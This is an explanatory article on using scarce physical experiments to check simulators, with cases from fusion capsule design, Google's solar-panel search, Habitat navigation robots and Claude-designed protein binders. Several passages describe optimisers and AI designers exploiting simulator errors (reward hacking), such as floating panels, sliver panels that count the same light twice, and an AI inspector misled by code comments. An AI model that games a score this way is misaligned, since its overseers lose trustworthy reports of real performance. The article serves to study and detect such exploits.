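# Using scarce physical experiments to check simulators and catch designs that exploit them

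## Why a simulated design needs physical trials, and what a trial can be spent on

A simulator is a computer model that predicts how a design would perform. It may be a physics code that solves equations for heat and motion, or a learned model fitted to earlier results. A physical trial is one real experiment on a built design, with its measurements. Engineers rely on simulators because a run usually costs far less than a physical trial. An optimiser can therefore score thousands of designs even when the trial budget, the number of physical trials a team can afford, is only a handful. Some designs will score well only because the simulator is wrong about them, and the team cannot tell which ones from the scores alone.

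Fusion research is a case near the extreme. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in Livermore, California, 192 beams strike the inside of a small gold cylinder. X-rays from the cylinder then crush a capsule the size of a small pea, which holds frozen deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough for long enough, it ignites and releases more energy than the lasers delivered. The outcome depends on many factors, including the thickness and material of each layer of the capsule, and there are far more combinations than anyone could test.

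*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) gives the choice of layers to an AI designer, an AI system that proposes designs and that its makers may also train on how those designs score. The system, MADA, is a group of language-model agents. A user states a goal in English. One agent turns it into input files for a physics code called MARBL, another runs the code on a supercomputer, and a third reads the results and picks the next designs. The system uses about 3,000 runs to train an emulator, a neural network that imitates the code. An emulator of this type produces a result in about two microseconds, while the code takes about five minutes. In the published demonstration, the agents varied five layer thicknesses and tried 20 capsules on the emulator in each round. By the ninth round, all 20 were above the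 Meldner curve, a theoretical line in fuel temperature and density beyond which the fuel should burn.

Researchers have since used the same assistant for larger jobs. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) let it steer 1,800 simulations of an instability that can spoil a capsule's implosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that the assistant started from a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule, ran thousands of simulations and arrived at a new target design. These successes were all in simulation, as MADA's designers acknowledge. Shachar and colleagues write that before such a workflow can choose real experiments, it will need calibration to experimental data, an account of the model's errors and validation against measurements.

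### How scarce the trials are

NIF carries out about ten full-scale experiments a year with deuterium–tritium fuel, according to *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023). In Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* (2025), Kelli Humbird, who leads a modelling group at Livermore, gave a looser figure of "a couple dozen" ignition attempts. At ten a year, testing the 3,000 capsules simulated for one emulator would take 300 years.

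The laser itself fires more often than this. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, NIF averaged 337 shots of all kinds a year between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, so full-scale fuel shots are a small share of its work. Ageing equipment also reduces the total. In fiscal year 2023, staff planned 380 shots and completed 311. The Omega laser in Rochester, New York, fires about 2,000 times a year, partly because it runs below the energy that damages laser glass. But it delivers at most 40 kilojoules, less than 2 per cent of NIF's maximum, and it heats the capsule directly, without the gold cylinder. Because of these differences, a team still needs a model to apply Omega's results to NIF.

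The experimental budget depends on the conditions a facility can provide as well as the number of shots. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, the facility's director explains that debris had damaged the final optics and that NIF had temporarily lowered its maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules (MJ) (Brunton, 2026). The two best shots to that date had each used about 2.05 MJ, so in February 2026 NIF could not have repeated its own record under the original conditions, however many shots it had available.

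High-quality simulation is scarce too. According to *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Fusion Energy* (Artigues, Chirtel and colleagues, 2026), simulating a single plasma from first principles takes days or weeks on the largest supercomputers in the world. The number of runs a design search needs depends on the method. Kustowski and colleagues use about 30,000 simulations to train an emulator with eight inputs, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Breaking the ICE* describes a machine-learning workflow that adjusted 17 parameters of a target at once using a few hundred. Even a few hundred week-long runs, one after another, would occupy such a supercomputer for years. Design searches therefore use models that need less computing time but leave out some of the physics.

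### Fidelity, discrepancy and gamed designs

A model's fidelity is how much of the real physics it keeps. Artigues and colleagues rank plasma models by fidelity. Kinetic models, at the top, follow how particles spread over positions and velocities. Fluid models, below them, keep only bulk quantities such as density and flow. Simple scaling laws are at the bottom.

Simulations of a NIF shot from March 2012, published by Clark and colleagues in 2016 and reproduced by Kustowski and colleagues, show how much closer to experiment a higher-fidelity model can come. With a perfectly symmetrical capsule, the simulated yield was 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons, nearly 80 times the measured yield of 4.2 × 10¹⁴. A two-dimensional simulation with the known imperfections gave 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which was 2.6 times the measured yield, and a three-dimensional one gave 6.0 × 10¹⁴, which was 1.4 times. The imperfection with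 the largest effect in two dimensions was the tent, the thin film that holds the capsule in place, which on its own cut the simulated yield fifteenfold. These results were published years after the shot, so the close match in three dimensions explains a known result but is much weaker evidence that the code could have forecast it.

The discrepancy is the difference between what a simulator predicts for a design and what a physical trial would show without measurement noise. For the 2012 capsule, the discrepancy of the three-dimensional simulation was about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ neutrons. A gamed design is one whose high simulated score comes from a simulator error and not from real performance, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, an optimiser working with a model that omits the tent could settle on a capsule that the tent would ruin. The exploit is the particular error that a gamed design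 uses, which in this example is the omission of the tent.

A single trial measures discrepancy only roughly, because no two built capsules are identical. In February 2025 an improved NIF target yielded 5 MJ. A retest of the design that April yielded 8.6 MJ, the record at the time, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. If a simulator had predicted 7 MJ, the February shot would have suggested that the prediction was too high, and the April shot that it was too low. The design that reached 1.3 MJ in August 2021 was even less repeatable, and Kustowski and colleagues report that repeat experiments were extremely sensitive to small variations.

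Calibration means adjusting a simulator so that it agrees better with measurements. *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (Kawamoto, 2021) describes models trained on both simulations and NIF data, and reports that prediction error fell from as much as 110 per cent to less than 7 per cent. Validation means checking a simulator's or a design's predictions against measurements that were not used to fit it, as when Livermore physicists estimated the probability of ignition before the successful shot of December 2022. A sufficiently flexible model can match any measurements it was fitted to, so new shots are needed to show that the improvement from calibration carries over.

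### Four uses for a trial

The most obvious thing to do with a physical trial is to build the capsule the team wants to use and see whether it works. In June 2025 a group led by Los Alamos National Laboratory did this with a version of the record-breaking target that had windows to let X-rays out. The windows might have prevented ignition, but the shot yielded 2.4 MJ, which showed that a target with windows can ignite. Little else follows from such a result, since a simulator may be right about one capsule and badly wrong about a similar one.

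A trial can instead help estimate the simulator's average error. The team picks designs at random from the whole batch, tests them, simulates each one under the conditions of its trial, and averages the differences between the simulated and measured results. This average can correct predictions about the batch, such as the mean yield of a family of capsules, for which no individual capsule matters much.

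Trials can also be used to search for the simulator's worst errors. The team tests designs whose predictions it has some reason to doubt, perhaps because two simulators give very different answers for the same design. A shot that performs poorly is useful here because it exposes an exploit before anyone relies on it. The team also has to look for excellent capsules that the simulator may have scored poorly. It won't discover these if it tests only the top-ranked designs.

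Finally, a trial can supply data for calibration. The best shots for this measure an uncertain quantity inside the simulator, and they may not involve a candidate design. Brunton describes a new instrument at NIF for measuring opacity, the degree to which hot material blocks X-rays. Simulations of implosions depend on opacity values, and very few experiments exist to check them. A shot that measures the opacity of iron could improve predictions for many capsules without directly testing any of them.

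These uses compete, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI designer proposes 1,000 capsules. For 990 of them, the simulator predicts yields between 3 and 5 MJ, and each prediction is exactly 1 MJ too high. The other ten have a very thin inner layer that would break up in a real shot, which the simulator does not model. It predicts 8 MJ for each of these, but each would yield 2 MJ. The average error across the batch is 1.05 MJ. The team has five shots, and its measurements are perfect.

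If the team uses all five shots on the top-ranked capsules, it finds that each yields 2 MJ and correctly rejects them. It also discovers the exploit by chance. But the average error in those five shots is 6 MJ, and subtracting that from every score would give a negative predicted yield for each of the 990 ordinary capsules.

Suppose the team draws five capsules at random instead. There is about a 95 per cent chance that it picks none of the ten gamed designs and finds an average error of 1 MJ, very near the true average for the batch. If it then subtracts 1 MJ from the best score, it will expect 7 MJ from a capsule that gives 2 MJ.

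Neither set of shots is much use for calibrating the simulator. The five top-ranked capsules all have the thin layer and the five random ones most likely do not, so neither set shows how the simulator's error changes with thickness. Five capsules at evenly spaced thicknesses would show this, even if the team wanted none of those designs. But once the team has adjusted the simulator to fit those five results, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence, and the team has no shots left to collect any.

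The scarcity of physical trials also affects how to judge the AI designer. Its supervisors can judge it by outcomes, which means grading how its designs perform, or by process, which means examining how it arrived at them, including which simulations it ran and whether it investigated a score that seemed too good. Ten shots a year can grade only a few proposals by real outcomes, and grading by simulator rewards gamed designs as readily as good ones. These limits are much of the reason to supervise the process as well.

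## How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

An optimiser can find a simulator's errors just by searching for high scores. A design's score is its true value plus the simulator's error for that design, so the search favours both good designs and designs that the simulator scores too highly. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, for decisions in general, even if the estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

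Suppose the simulator's errors average zero. Let B be the design that is truly best and W the design with the highest score. We did not pick B for its score, so its score equals its true value on average. W's score is never lower than B's, so W's average score is at least B's true value. W's true value cannot be higher than B's, so W's score is too high on average, unless the errors are so small that B always wins.

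The size of the disappointment depends on the number of options and how much they differ. If three options have the same true value, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. If the true values are one unit apart, it is on average 0.54 too high, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures. The original paper gave 0.22 for the second case because its simulation contained a mistake, which an engineering consultant pointed out.

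The effect grows with more options. Suppose an AI designer proposes 1,000 designs whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator's errors independently follow the same distribution. Each score is the sum of true value and error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. True value and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's true value is only about 2.3.

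Choosing by score still secures about 70 per cent of the possible gain, since a design picked at random has a true value of 0 on average and the best of the 1,000 has a true value of about 3.2. Searching 10,000 designs would raise the winner's score to 5.4 and its true value to 2.7.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each score towards what the team would have expected before seeing it. In this example, the adjustment halves every score. In general, it multiplies a score's distance from the mean by the ratio of the variance of the true values to the variance of the scores. If the simulator is equally reliable for every design, the same design wins, but the team expects less of it. If the simulator is less reliable for some designs, their scores shrink more, and a different design may win.

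### When a few designs have an exploit

If five of the 1,000 designs also have an exploit that adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the true value, one of those five will almost certainly win. The best of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 10 + 1.16 × 1.41 = 11.6. Its true value is half of the 1.6 points that don't come from the exploit, or about 0.8. If the team halved the score, which was the right adjustment for ordinary error, it would expect 5.8.

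Ordinary error shrinks the gain from a search, but a larger search still finds better designs. When some designs exploit the simulator, a larger search can give a worse result. If the team scored only 100 of these designs, picked at random, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of them exploited the simulator, and the winner would then be worth about 1.8. Averaged over all possible draws, the winner would be worth about 1.1, which is more than the 0.8 from searching all 1,000.

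Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They study the learned scores that developers use to train language models, but their theorems apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. Suppose a team accepts every design that scores above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, the average true value of the accepted designs keeps rising, provided true values have no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, but the true values are not, the average falls back to that of a design picked at random.

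The example with five gamed designs lies between these cases. Its exploit adds a fixed 10 points, so the search still ranks the gamed designs by true value and ordinary error, and the winner is a little better than a random design. With heavy-tailed errors, by contrast, a larger search keeps finding larger exploits. Both theorems also require the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is in practice. In engineering, an exploit may well reduce real performance, as the thin inner layer does in the earlier capsule example, and then the winner would be worse than a random design.

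An optimiser can exploit a simulator's errors without understanding the simulator. Reward hacking is the machine-learning term for scoring well without doing the intended task, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to produce it. Using a different search algorithm is unlikely to help. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error on a reward, have produced closely related exploits in simulated walking creatures. One search produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet.

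### Simulation optimisation bias

Robotics researchers meet the optimiser's curse when they train a policy, the rule that a robot uses to choose its actions. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias. They do not know a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so they train on many simulators with different values, a method known as domain randomisation. Ideally they would find the policy with the best average performance over every simulator they consider possible. In practice they can average over only a sample of *n* simulators. The bias is

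E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where θ is a policy, J(θ) is its average performance over all the simulators, Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over the sample, and E is the average over all the samples that the researchers might have drawn.

The bias is never negative. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. Over many samples, the truly best policy's score averages max J(θ), so the highest score averages at least that. Individual simulators may be too easy or too hard, but the policy that scores highest on a sample is one that the sample happens to suit. A larger sample reduces the bias.

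Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a passenger in a catapult who may be on Mars or on Venus and wants to fly as low as possible. A sample of 30 simulated planets seldom contains Mars and Venus in exactly the right proportions, and the best catapult setting for the sample exploits the imbalance. They calculate the bias to be about 0.9 metres of height.

The SPOTA algorithm estimates the bias by comparing policies, because calculating it directly would require the truly best policy, which is unknown. SPOTA trains a candidate policy on one sample of simulators. It then draws several new samples and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. It runs the candidate and each reference on that reference's simulators, with the same starting positions and noise. If the references do much better, the candidate has probably fitted the peculiarities of its own sample, and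 SPOTA starts again with more simulators. It stops when an upper confidence limit on the performance gap falls below a chosen threshold.

The reference policies were trained on the simulators used for the comparison, so the measured gap tends to overstate how far the candidate is from the best policy. On average, the overstatement equals the simulation optimisation bias, so a small measured gap implies a small bias. This holds only if training finds the best reference policies, which reinforcement learning cannot guarantee.

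Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single simulator failed in all but two trials, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. Most of the policies trained with domain randomisation worked without further training. But the successful policies included some from an older method that does not estimate the gap, so the experiment is better evidence for training on varied simulators than for SPOTA's stopping rule.

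SPOTA also assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulators. If all of them omit the same piece of physics, the candidate and the references can share an exploit, and the gap between them will be small. There was some sign of this problem with the pole and cart, where every policy did worse on the real machine than in simulation. Muratore and colleagues suspect effects they had not modelled, such as wear in a plastic gear.

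### Solar panels that floated

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search at Google that found one exploit after another. The aim was to arrange solar panels to collect more energy than a flat panel on the same roof. At 7 a.m. at midsummer in Boston, a flat panel captures only about a third of the direct sunlight it would if it faced the sun. Bernardi and colleagues had shown in 2012 that panels set at several angles, in shapes such as an open cube, can collect more.

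The simulator represents a structure as a set of triangular panels. At six-minute intervals through 21 June 2011, it works out the sun's position over Boston. It divides each panel into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shade. Otherwise, the simulator calculates how much light the cell absorbs and follows the reflected light for one bounce. It then adds up the energy for the day. The AI designer, ERA, uses a language model to rewrite the program that generates a structure, and the simulator scores each new version.

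The first search found structures that scored about four times as high as the flat panel. Some of their panels hung in mid-air near the top of the permitted space, where slanting light could pass beneath them. The simulator did not require panels to be supported. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, identified the exploit and proposed a patch. The patched code starts from the panels that touch the ground, moves from panel to panel through shared corners, and heavily penalises any structure with a panel it cannot reach.

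The next search again produced very high scores, this time from slivers less than a millimetre across and from overlapping stacked panels. At such small distances, rounding errors made the ray tracer miss solid surfaces, so light passed through one panel to the next and the simulator could count the same sunlight more than once. Other structures extended beyond the permitted space to avoid shadows. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels, enforced the boundary and ran the search again under three limits on panel area.

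| Structure | Panel area allowed, relative to the flat panel | Simulated daily energy, relative to the flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
| Best design, small area | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (2012 design) | 5 | 2.24 |
| Best design, same area as the cube | 5 | 2.30 |
| Best design, large area | 20 | 2.29 |

After the patches, the best design with the cube's panel area collected 2.9 per cent more energy than the cube. The small-area design may be more useful, since it collected 89 per cent as much energy as the cube with 40 per cent less material. Brenner and colleagues built none of these structures, and their simulation covers only direct sunlight on one midsummer day. The optimiser's curse also applies to the new designs, because each was selected from many candidates, but not to the cube, which people had designed years earlier. The 2.9 per cent lead could therefore easily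 disappear in a physical trial.

The patches also have errors. The patch for floating panels would accept a panel that hangs from a single corner, which might be impossible to build. It would reject a panel on a thin steel post, because the simulator has no posts, so it may have excluded some good designs.

### What a team can check without a trial

Antigravity and a human expert found the solar exploits by inspecting the winning structures. Inspection works best when an exploit is visible, such as a floating panel. But a fusion capsule would look normal even if it scored well only because the simulator left out its supporting tent.

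People and AI systems also find it easier to recognise an exploit they have seen before. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on users of AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models modify programs to raise a score. Before a run, a critique agent compared the user's set-up with a list of common exploits. It was good at catching those, but new ones often appeared once the search had begun. In one case the program had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length". AI inspectors can also be misled. *AI Finds A Way* describes one that based its verdict on a program's misleading comments instead of its code.

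Conservation laws can rule out some scores before anyone looks at the design. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) applies one to language-model agents that design neutron instruments, which guide neutrons from a source to a sample. Mirrors and guides cannot pack neutrons more densely in position and direction than the source does, so the intensity at a detector cannot exceed the source's brightness multiplied by the detector's area and by the ranges of angle and wavelength it accepts. On tasks that reward high intensity, *NeutronGym* rejects any design that scores more than 10 per cent above this limit.

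A similar rule would probably have caught the solar slivers. At any moment, a structure can absorb no more direct sunlight than falls on its outline as seen from the sun, and counting the same light twice can push the total above that limit. The floating panels would have passed, since they break no law of optics. A poor design would also have passed if its false score was still below the limit.

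A rough energy estimate can reveal simpler mistakes. Brenner and colleagues describe a space 20 metres square and report that the flat panel collects about 1,012 milliwatt-hours in a day. At the 12 per cent efficiency they assume, a panel of that size would collect hundreds of kilowatt-hours on a clear June day, so the lengths and energies cannot both be right. The comparisons between structures can still hold if all of them share the same scale. The large-area design in the table scored lower than the design found under the limit of 5, even though a search with a limit of 20 could have returned that same design. The larger search therefore did not find the best design, but Brenner and colleagues take the lower score as a hint of a physical ceiling.

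To look for numerical errors, the team can repeat a simulation with a finer mesh, more rays or shorter time steps. A sound design's score should settle as the calculation improves, while a sliver that slips between rays should lose its advantage. If the error comes from rounding, more rays may not help, and the team will need to calculate the geometry more precisely. None of these refinements adds missing physics, so the floating panels' score would settle too, even though the simulation leaves out physics that the design depends on.

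A second, independently written simulator is unlikely to have the same rounding errors, but it may well leave out the same physics. Another ray tracer would also let panels float unless its developers had thought about supports.

Ding and Do also recommend checking the test itself. Before they accept a family of design tasks, they try to pass it without designing anything, for instance by giving one fixed answer to every task or copying numbers from the instructions. Four of their own task designs failed. One family passed the fixed-answer check, but a single class of designs could still solve a quarter of its tasks. An engineering team could do something similar by running designs it knows are bad through its simulator, though this would uncover only the exploits those designs use.

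### Robots that could not slide

Habitat is a simulator in which AI agents learn to navigate scanned buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents that do better in Habitat also do better on a real robot. They placed cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned it in 3D, and tested nine trained agents on the same routes in the room and in the scan. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours of robot time.

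Nearly all the agents reached their goals almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603.

One reason was that Habitat let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it, while the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line between its two ends, even if that line went through the wall, so some paths came out shorter than any real path could be.

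A second simulator might well have repeated the error, because sliding was the default in at least two others and common elsewhere. Sliding makes movement smooth for human users, so it would not have looked obviously wrong to someone inspecting the simulator. A design can also exploit weaknesses in a physical trial, but here the bumper stopped the robot whether or not anyone had thought about sliding.

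Kadian and colleagues then switched sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the simulated movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for the path score from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of agent pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by path score fell from nine to five, out of 36.

The repaired correlations are probably too high. Kadian and colleagues compared 22 combinations of settings with the same real runs and reported the best, so the optimiser's curse applies to the settings. With only nine agents, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 is about 0.41 to 0.97. The best combination also had no movement error, which is odd because real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of that error was wrong.

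They also write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their average results are milder. The three agents trained with sliding had middling path scores on the robot, between 0.58 and 0.64, while the six trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. Two of the three trained with sliding had scored about 0.2 higher in the original simulator than on the robot.

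Later work supports the idea that a simulator predicts real performance better when it closely copies the real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real robot performance on four tasks with performance in two sets of simulations. For a general-purpose benchmark, the correlation was −0.475, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. For simulations that mirrored the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

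The sliding error has persisted. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found that Habitat still allowed sliding by default and that the developers of a published navigation method had left it on. With sliding, an agent of that design reached its goal in 83.6 per cent of simulated runs. When Monaci and colleagues trained and tested one without sliding, it succeeded in only 31.7 per cent. A rival agent, whose designers had first trained its vision system to compare views, fell only from 90.5 to 81.7 per cent, so sliding had hidden most of the gap between the two methods.

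Training with sliding still helped the weaker agent. It then succeeded in 54.6 per cent of runs without sliding, and in 65.7 per cent after some further training without sliding. Monaci and colleagues suggest that agents that cannot slide keep getting stuck, and so get little practice at the last few metres of a route. But training with sliding reduced the stronger agent's success rate without sliding from 81.7 to 59.5 per cent. All these tests took place in simulation, so it is still unknown how either agent would perform on a real robot.

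## Testing a chosen design on held-back trials

Kadian and colleagues learned how badly Habitat predicted success only because they also ran their agents on a real robot. A team can plan such a check for a new design with held-back trials, which are physical trials whose conditions and results played no part in making or choosing the design or tuning the simulator. The team freezes the design, records the predicted result and a rule for passing, draws the test conditions at random, runs the trial, and compares the result with the prediction.

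*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a large test that followed most of this procedure. Two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed binders for 16 target proteins. Binders are small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target. In each campaign, a model chose where on the target to bind, ran open-source design software and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

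Freezing the design stops a team from adjusting it to suit the test, or from trying several versions and reporting only the best. The team should freeze everything that affects performance, including control software and manufacturing instructions. Anthropic fixed its instructions to the models before the campaigns began and ordered every listed protein exactly as the models had delivered it.

Recording the prediction and the pass rule stops the team from redefining success after a disappointing result. The team should also store the exact version of the simulator, to compute a prediction for whatever conditions are drawn. The pass rule has to allow for ordinary variation between builds. NIF's two 2025 shots of the same target design gave such different results that a rule requiring agreement within 10 per cent could reject a good simulator.

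The rule should also cover trials that go wrong. In Anthropic's test, one target clumped together and gave no usable measurements, so the report excludes the 120 designs for that target. That is reasonable, but counting them as failures would lower the overall success rate from 26.8 to 24.6 per cent, and it is better to decide how to count them before seeing the results. Anthropic also wrote its rule for combining the two laboratories' measurements after both had reported, though this made little difference. The combining rule counts 354 of 1,320 designs as binders, while the laboratory that received all of them had itself classified 336 as binders.

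Drawing the test conditions at random after freezing the design prevents the designer from fitting the design to them. Google's solar search scored every structure on one midsummer day in Boston, and a structure tuned to that day might do badly in March. If the team draws ten dates from the whole year, a good average result is evidence about the whole year, but not about conditions the draw excluded, such as other cities.

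The people who run the trial should not know which designs the team favours, in case they treat those more carefully. Anthropic shuffled its orders and removed anything that showed which model had made each protein or how the protein had been ranked. Neither laboratory saw the other's data. It also helps to test something that ought to work. None of the 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound to it, but a known binder did, so the fault lay in the designs, not the measurement.

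Finally, the team applies the rule as written and reports every trial. If it repeats only the failed trials, some will pass by luck. If the designer changes the design in response to a result, the new version needs new trials, because the old ones are no longer held back.

### What a few trials can show

One trial is often enough to expose a large exploit. Suppose a simulator predicts that a solar structure will collect four times as much energy as a flat panel, as Google's simulator did for its floating panels, but the built structure collects only as much as the flat panel. If builds and measurements vary by 20 per cent, the standard deviation around the predicted value is 0.8 times the flat panel's output. The measured result is then 3.75 standard deviations below the prediction, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain it.

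Small advantages take far more trials to confirm. If the 2.9 per cent lead of Google's design over the open cube is real and measurements vary by 5 per cent, a team would need about 47 of each structure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lead with a standard test at the 5 per cent level.

A design may also work in most conditions and fail in a few. If it fails in a fraction *p* of conditions, and the team draws each trial independently, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

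*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A design with a higher failure rate than this would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests.

| Trials, all passed | Upper limit on failure rate | Chance that a design failing in 50% of conditions passes them all | Chance that a design failing in 5% of conditions passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 45% | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% | 60% |
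| 20 | 14% | below 0.01% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | below 0.01% | 5% |

Ten trials will almost certainly expose a design that games the simulator so grossly that it fails half the time, but a design that fails in one condition in 20 will more often than not pass all ten. Showing that the failure rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 trials without a failure, or about six years at NIF's rate of ten full-scale fuel shots a year. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299. If the design fails once, the team needs 93 trials in all to support the 5 per cent limit.

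A team can learn more from each trial if it measures how far the design was from failing. A capsule that yields twice the required energy in every shot is more reassuring than one that barely passes. But to estimate a failure rate from that margin, the team has to assume how results vary in conditions it has not tested, and those may be where an exploit appears.

### Stopping a test early

A team that requires 59 passes can stop at the first failure. If the design fails in one condition in five, finding that failure takes five trials on average, so rejecting bad designs uses little of the trial budget.

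Extending a test that a design has not passed raises the chance of accepting a bad design. Suppose a design succeeds in only half its trials, and the team wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting it. Any one of three rules would meet that limit: five successes in five trials (which this design would achieve 3.1 per cent of the time), at least seven in eight (3.5 per cent) or at least nine in 11 (3.3 per cent). But if the team runs five trials, extends the test to eight if the design does not pass, and then to 11 if it still has not passed, the design's total chance of passing is 6.3 per cent. If the team kept extending the test without limit, the design would almost certainly pass eventually.

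A sequential test avoids this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of a false result among all the occasions on which the team might stop. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for comparing two robot policies by their successes and failures. The team chooses the permitted chance of a false result and the maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, STEP computes whether to declare either policy better or continue testing for every possible pair of success counts at every point in the test.

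To find these decisions, STEP assumes the two policies are equally good and calculates, for many possible success rates, the chance of reaching each pair of counts without having stopped earlier. It then marks as many pairs as possible for stopping while keeping the chance of a false result within the amount allowed so far. In the published experiments, this allowance grew by the same amount after each trial.

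Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to a two-armed robot that folded a towel. An early version of the robot's policy succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 runs, and a later version in 92 per cent of 50. With a preset maximum of 50 runs per policy, the test would have stopped after 19 runs of each. With a maximum of 500, it would have stopped after 23, so allowing for a much longer test would have added only four runs per policy. In a second task, cleaning up a spill, they compared one policy's performance with familiar and unfamiliar objects. The success rates differed by 52 percentage points, and STEP needed between 8 and 13 runs in each setting.

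The method saved no runs when the success rates were close. In two comparisons of robots placing a carrot on a plate, the rates differed by 8 and 9 percentage points, and 100 runs on each side were too few to reach a decision. The towel result has a different limitation, which the statistics do not remove. The team chose five starting arrangements and repeated each ten times, so the 50 runs are good evidence about those arrangements but weaker evidence about others.

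Some sequential tests need no preset maximum number of trials, but they are often slower to detect small differences. In a simulated task with success rates of 40 and 56 per cent, one such test took 192 runs per policy and STEP took 131. A team with a fixed number of trials already knows its maximum, so it has little reason to use the slower kind of test.

### Choosing which designs to audit

When an AI designer delivers a large batch, the team can audit only some of it. Suppose ten designs in a batch of 200 are gamed, and one trial is enough to expose any of them. If the team audits ten designs at random, the chance that the first is sound is 190/200, the chance that the next is also sound is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 59 per cent chance that all ten audited designs are sound, so the team has about a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one gamed design.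 It would need 51 audits to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

Auditing the ten top scorers will usually find an exploit sooner, because exploits raise scores. If the exploit is large enough to put all ten gamed designs at the top, every audit finds one. A smaller exploit might leave them between 11th and 40th place, where the same audits would miss them all. The team could instead pick ten designs at random from the top 40, which would catch at least one gamed design 96 per cent of the time. Re-scoring the leading designs with a better simulator first could also narrow the search.

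Results from the top scorers do not estimate the simulator's error across the batch. In the earlier capsule example they exaggerated the error, but they can also understate it. Across 41 ranked lists in Anthropic's protein test, 49 per cent of the first-place designs bound to their targets, compared with 28 per cent of all the designs on the lists. Testing only the first design on each list would have made the batch look much better than it was.

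Random audits let a team estimate how much of the whole batch exploits the simulator. If ten randomly chosen designs all pass, the team can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 26 per cent of the batch does so, by the same calculation as for failures in a single design. This is a weak limit, and a few serious exploits could easily remain, so a team that wants both an estimate and a search for exploits needs some random trials and some targeted ones.

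### Protein binders in the laboratory

Protein design provides far more physical trials than fusion does. The simulators are neural networks that predict the shape a binder and its target will form together and give a confidence score for the prediction. Designers commonly use this score to decide which proteins to make. In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) examined 3,766 designs for 15 targets that laboratories had already tested. They predicted the shape of every binder-target pair again with the same set of networks to compare scores fairly across projects.

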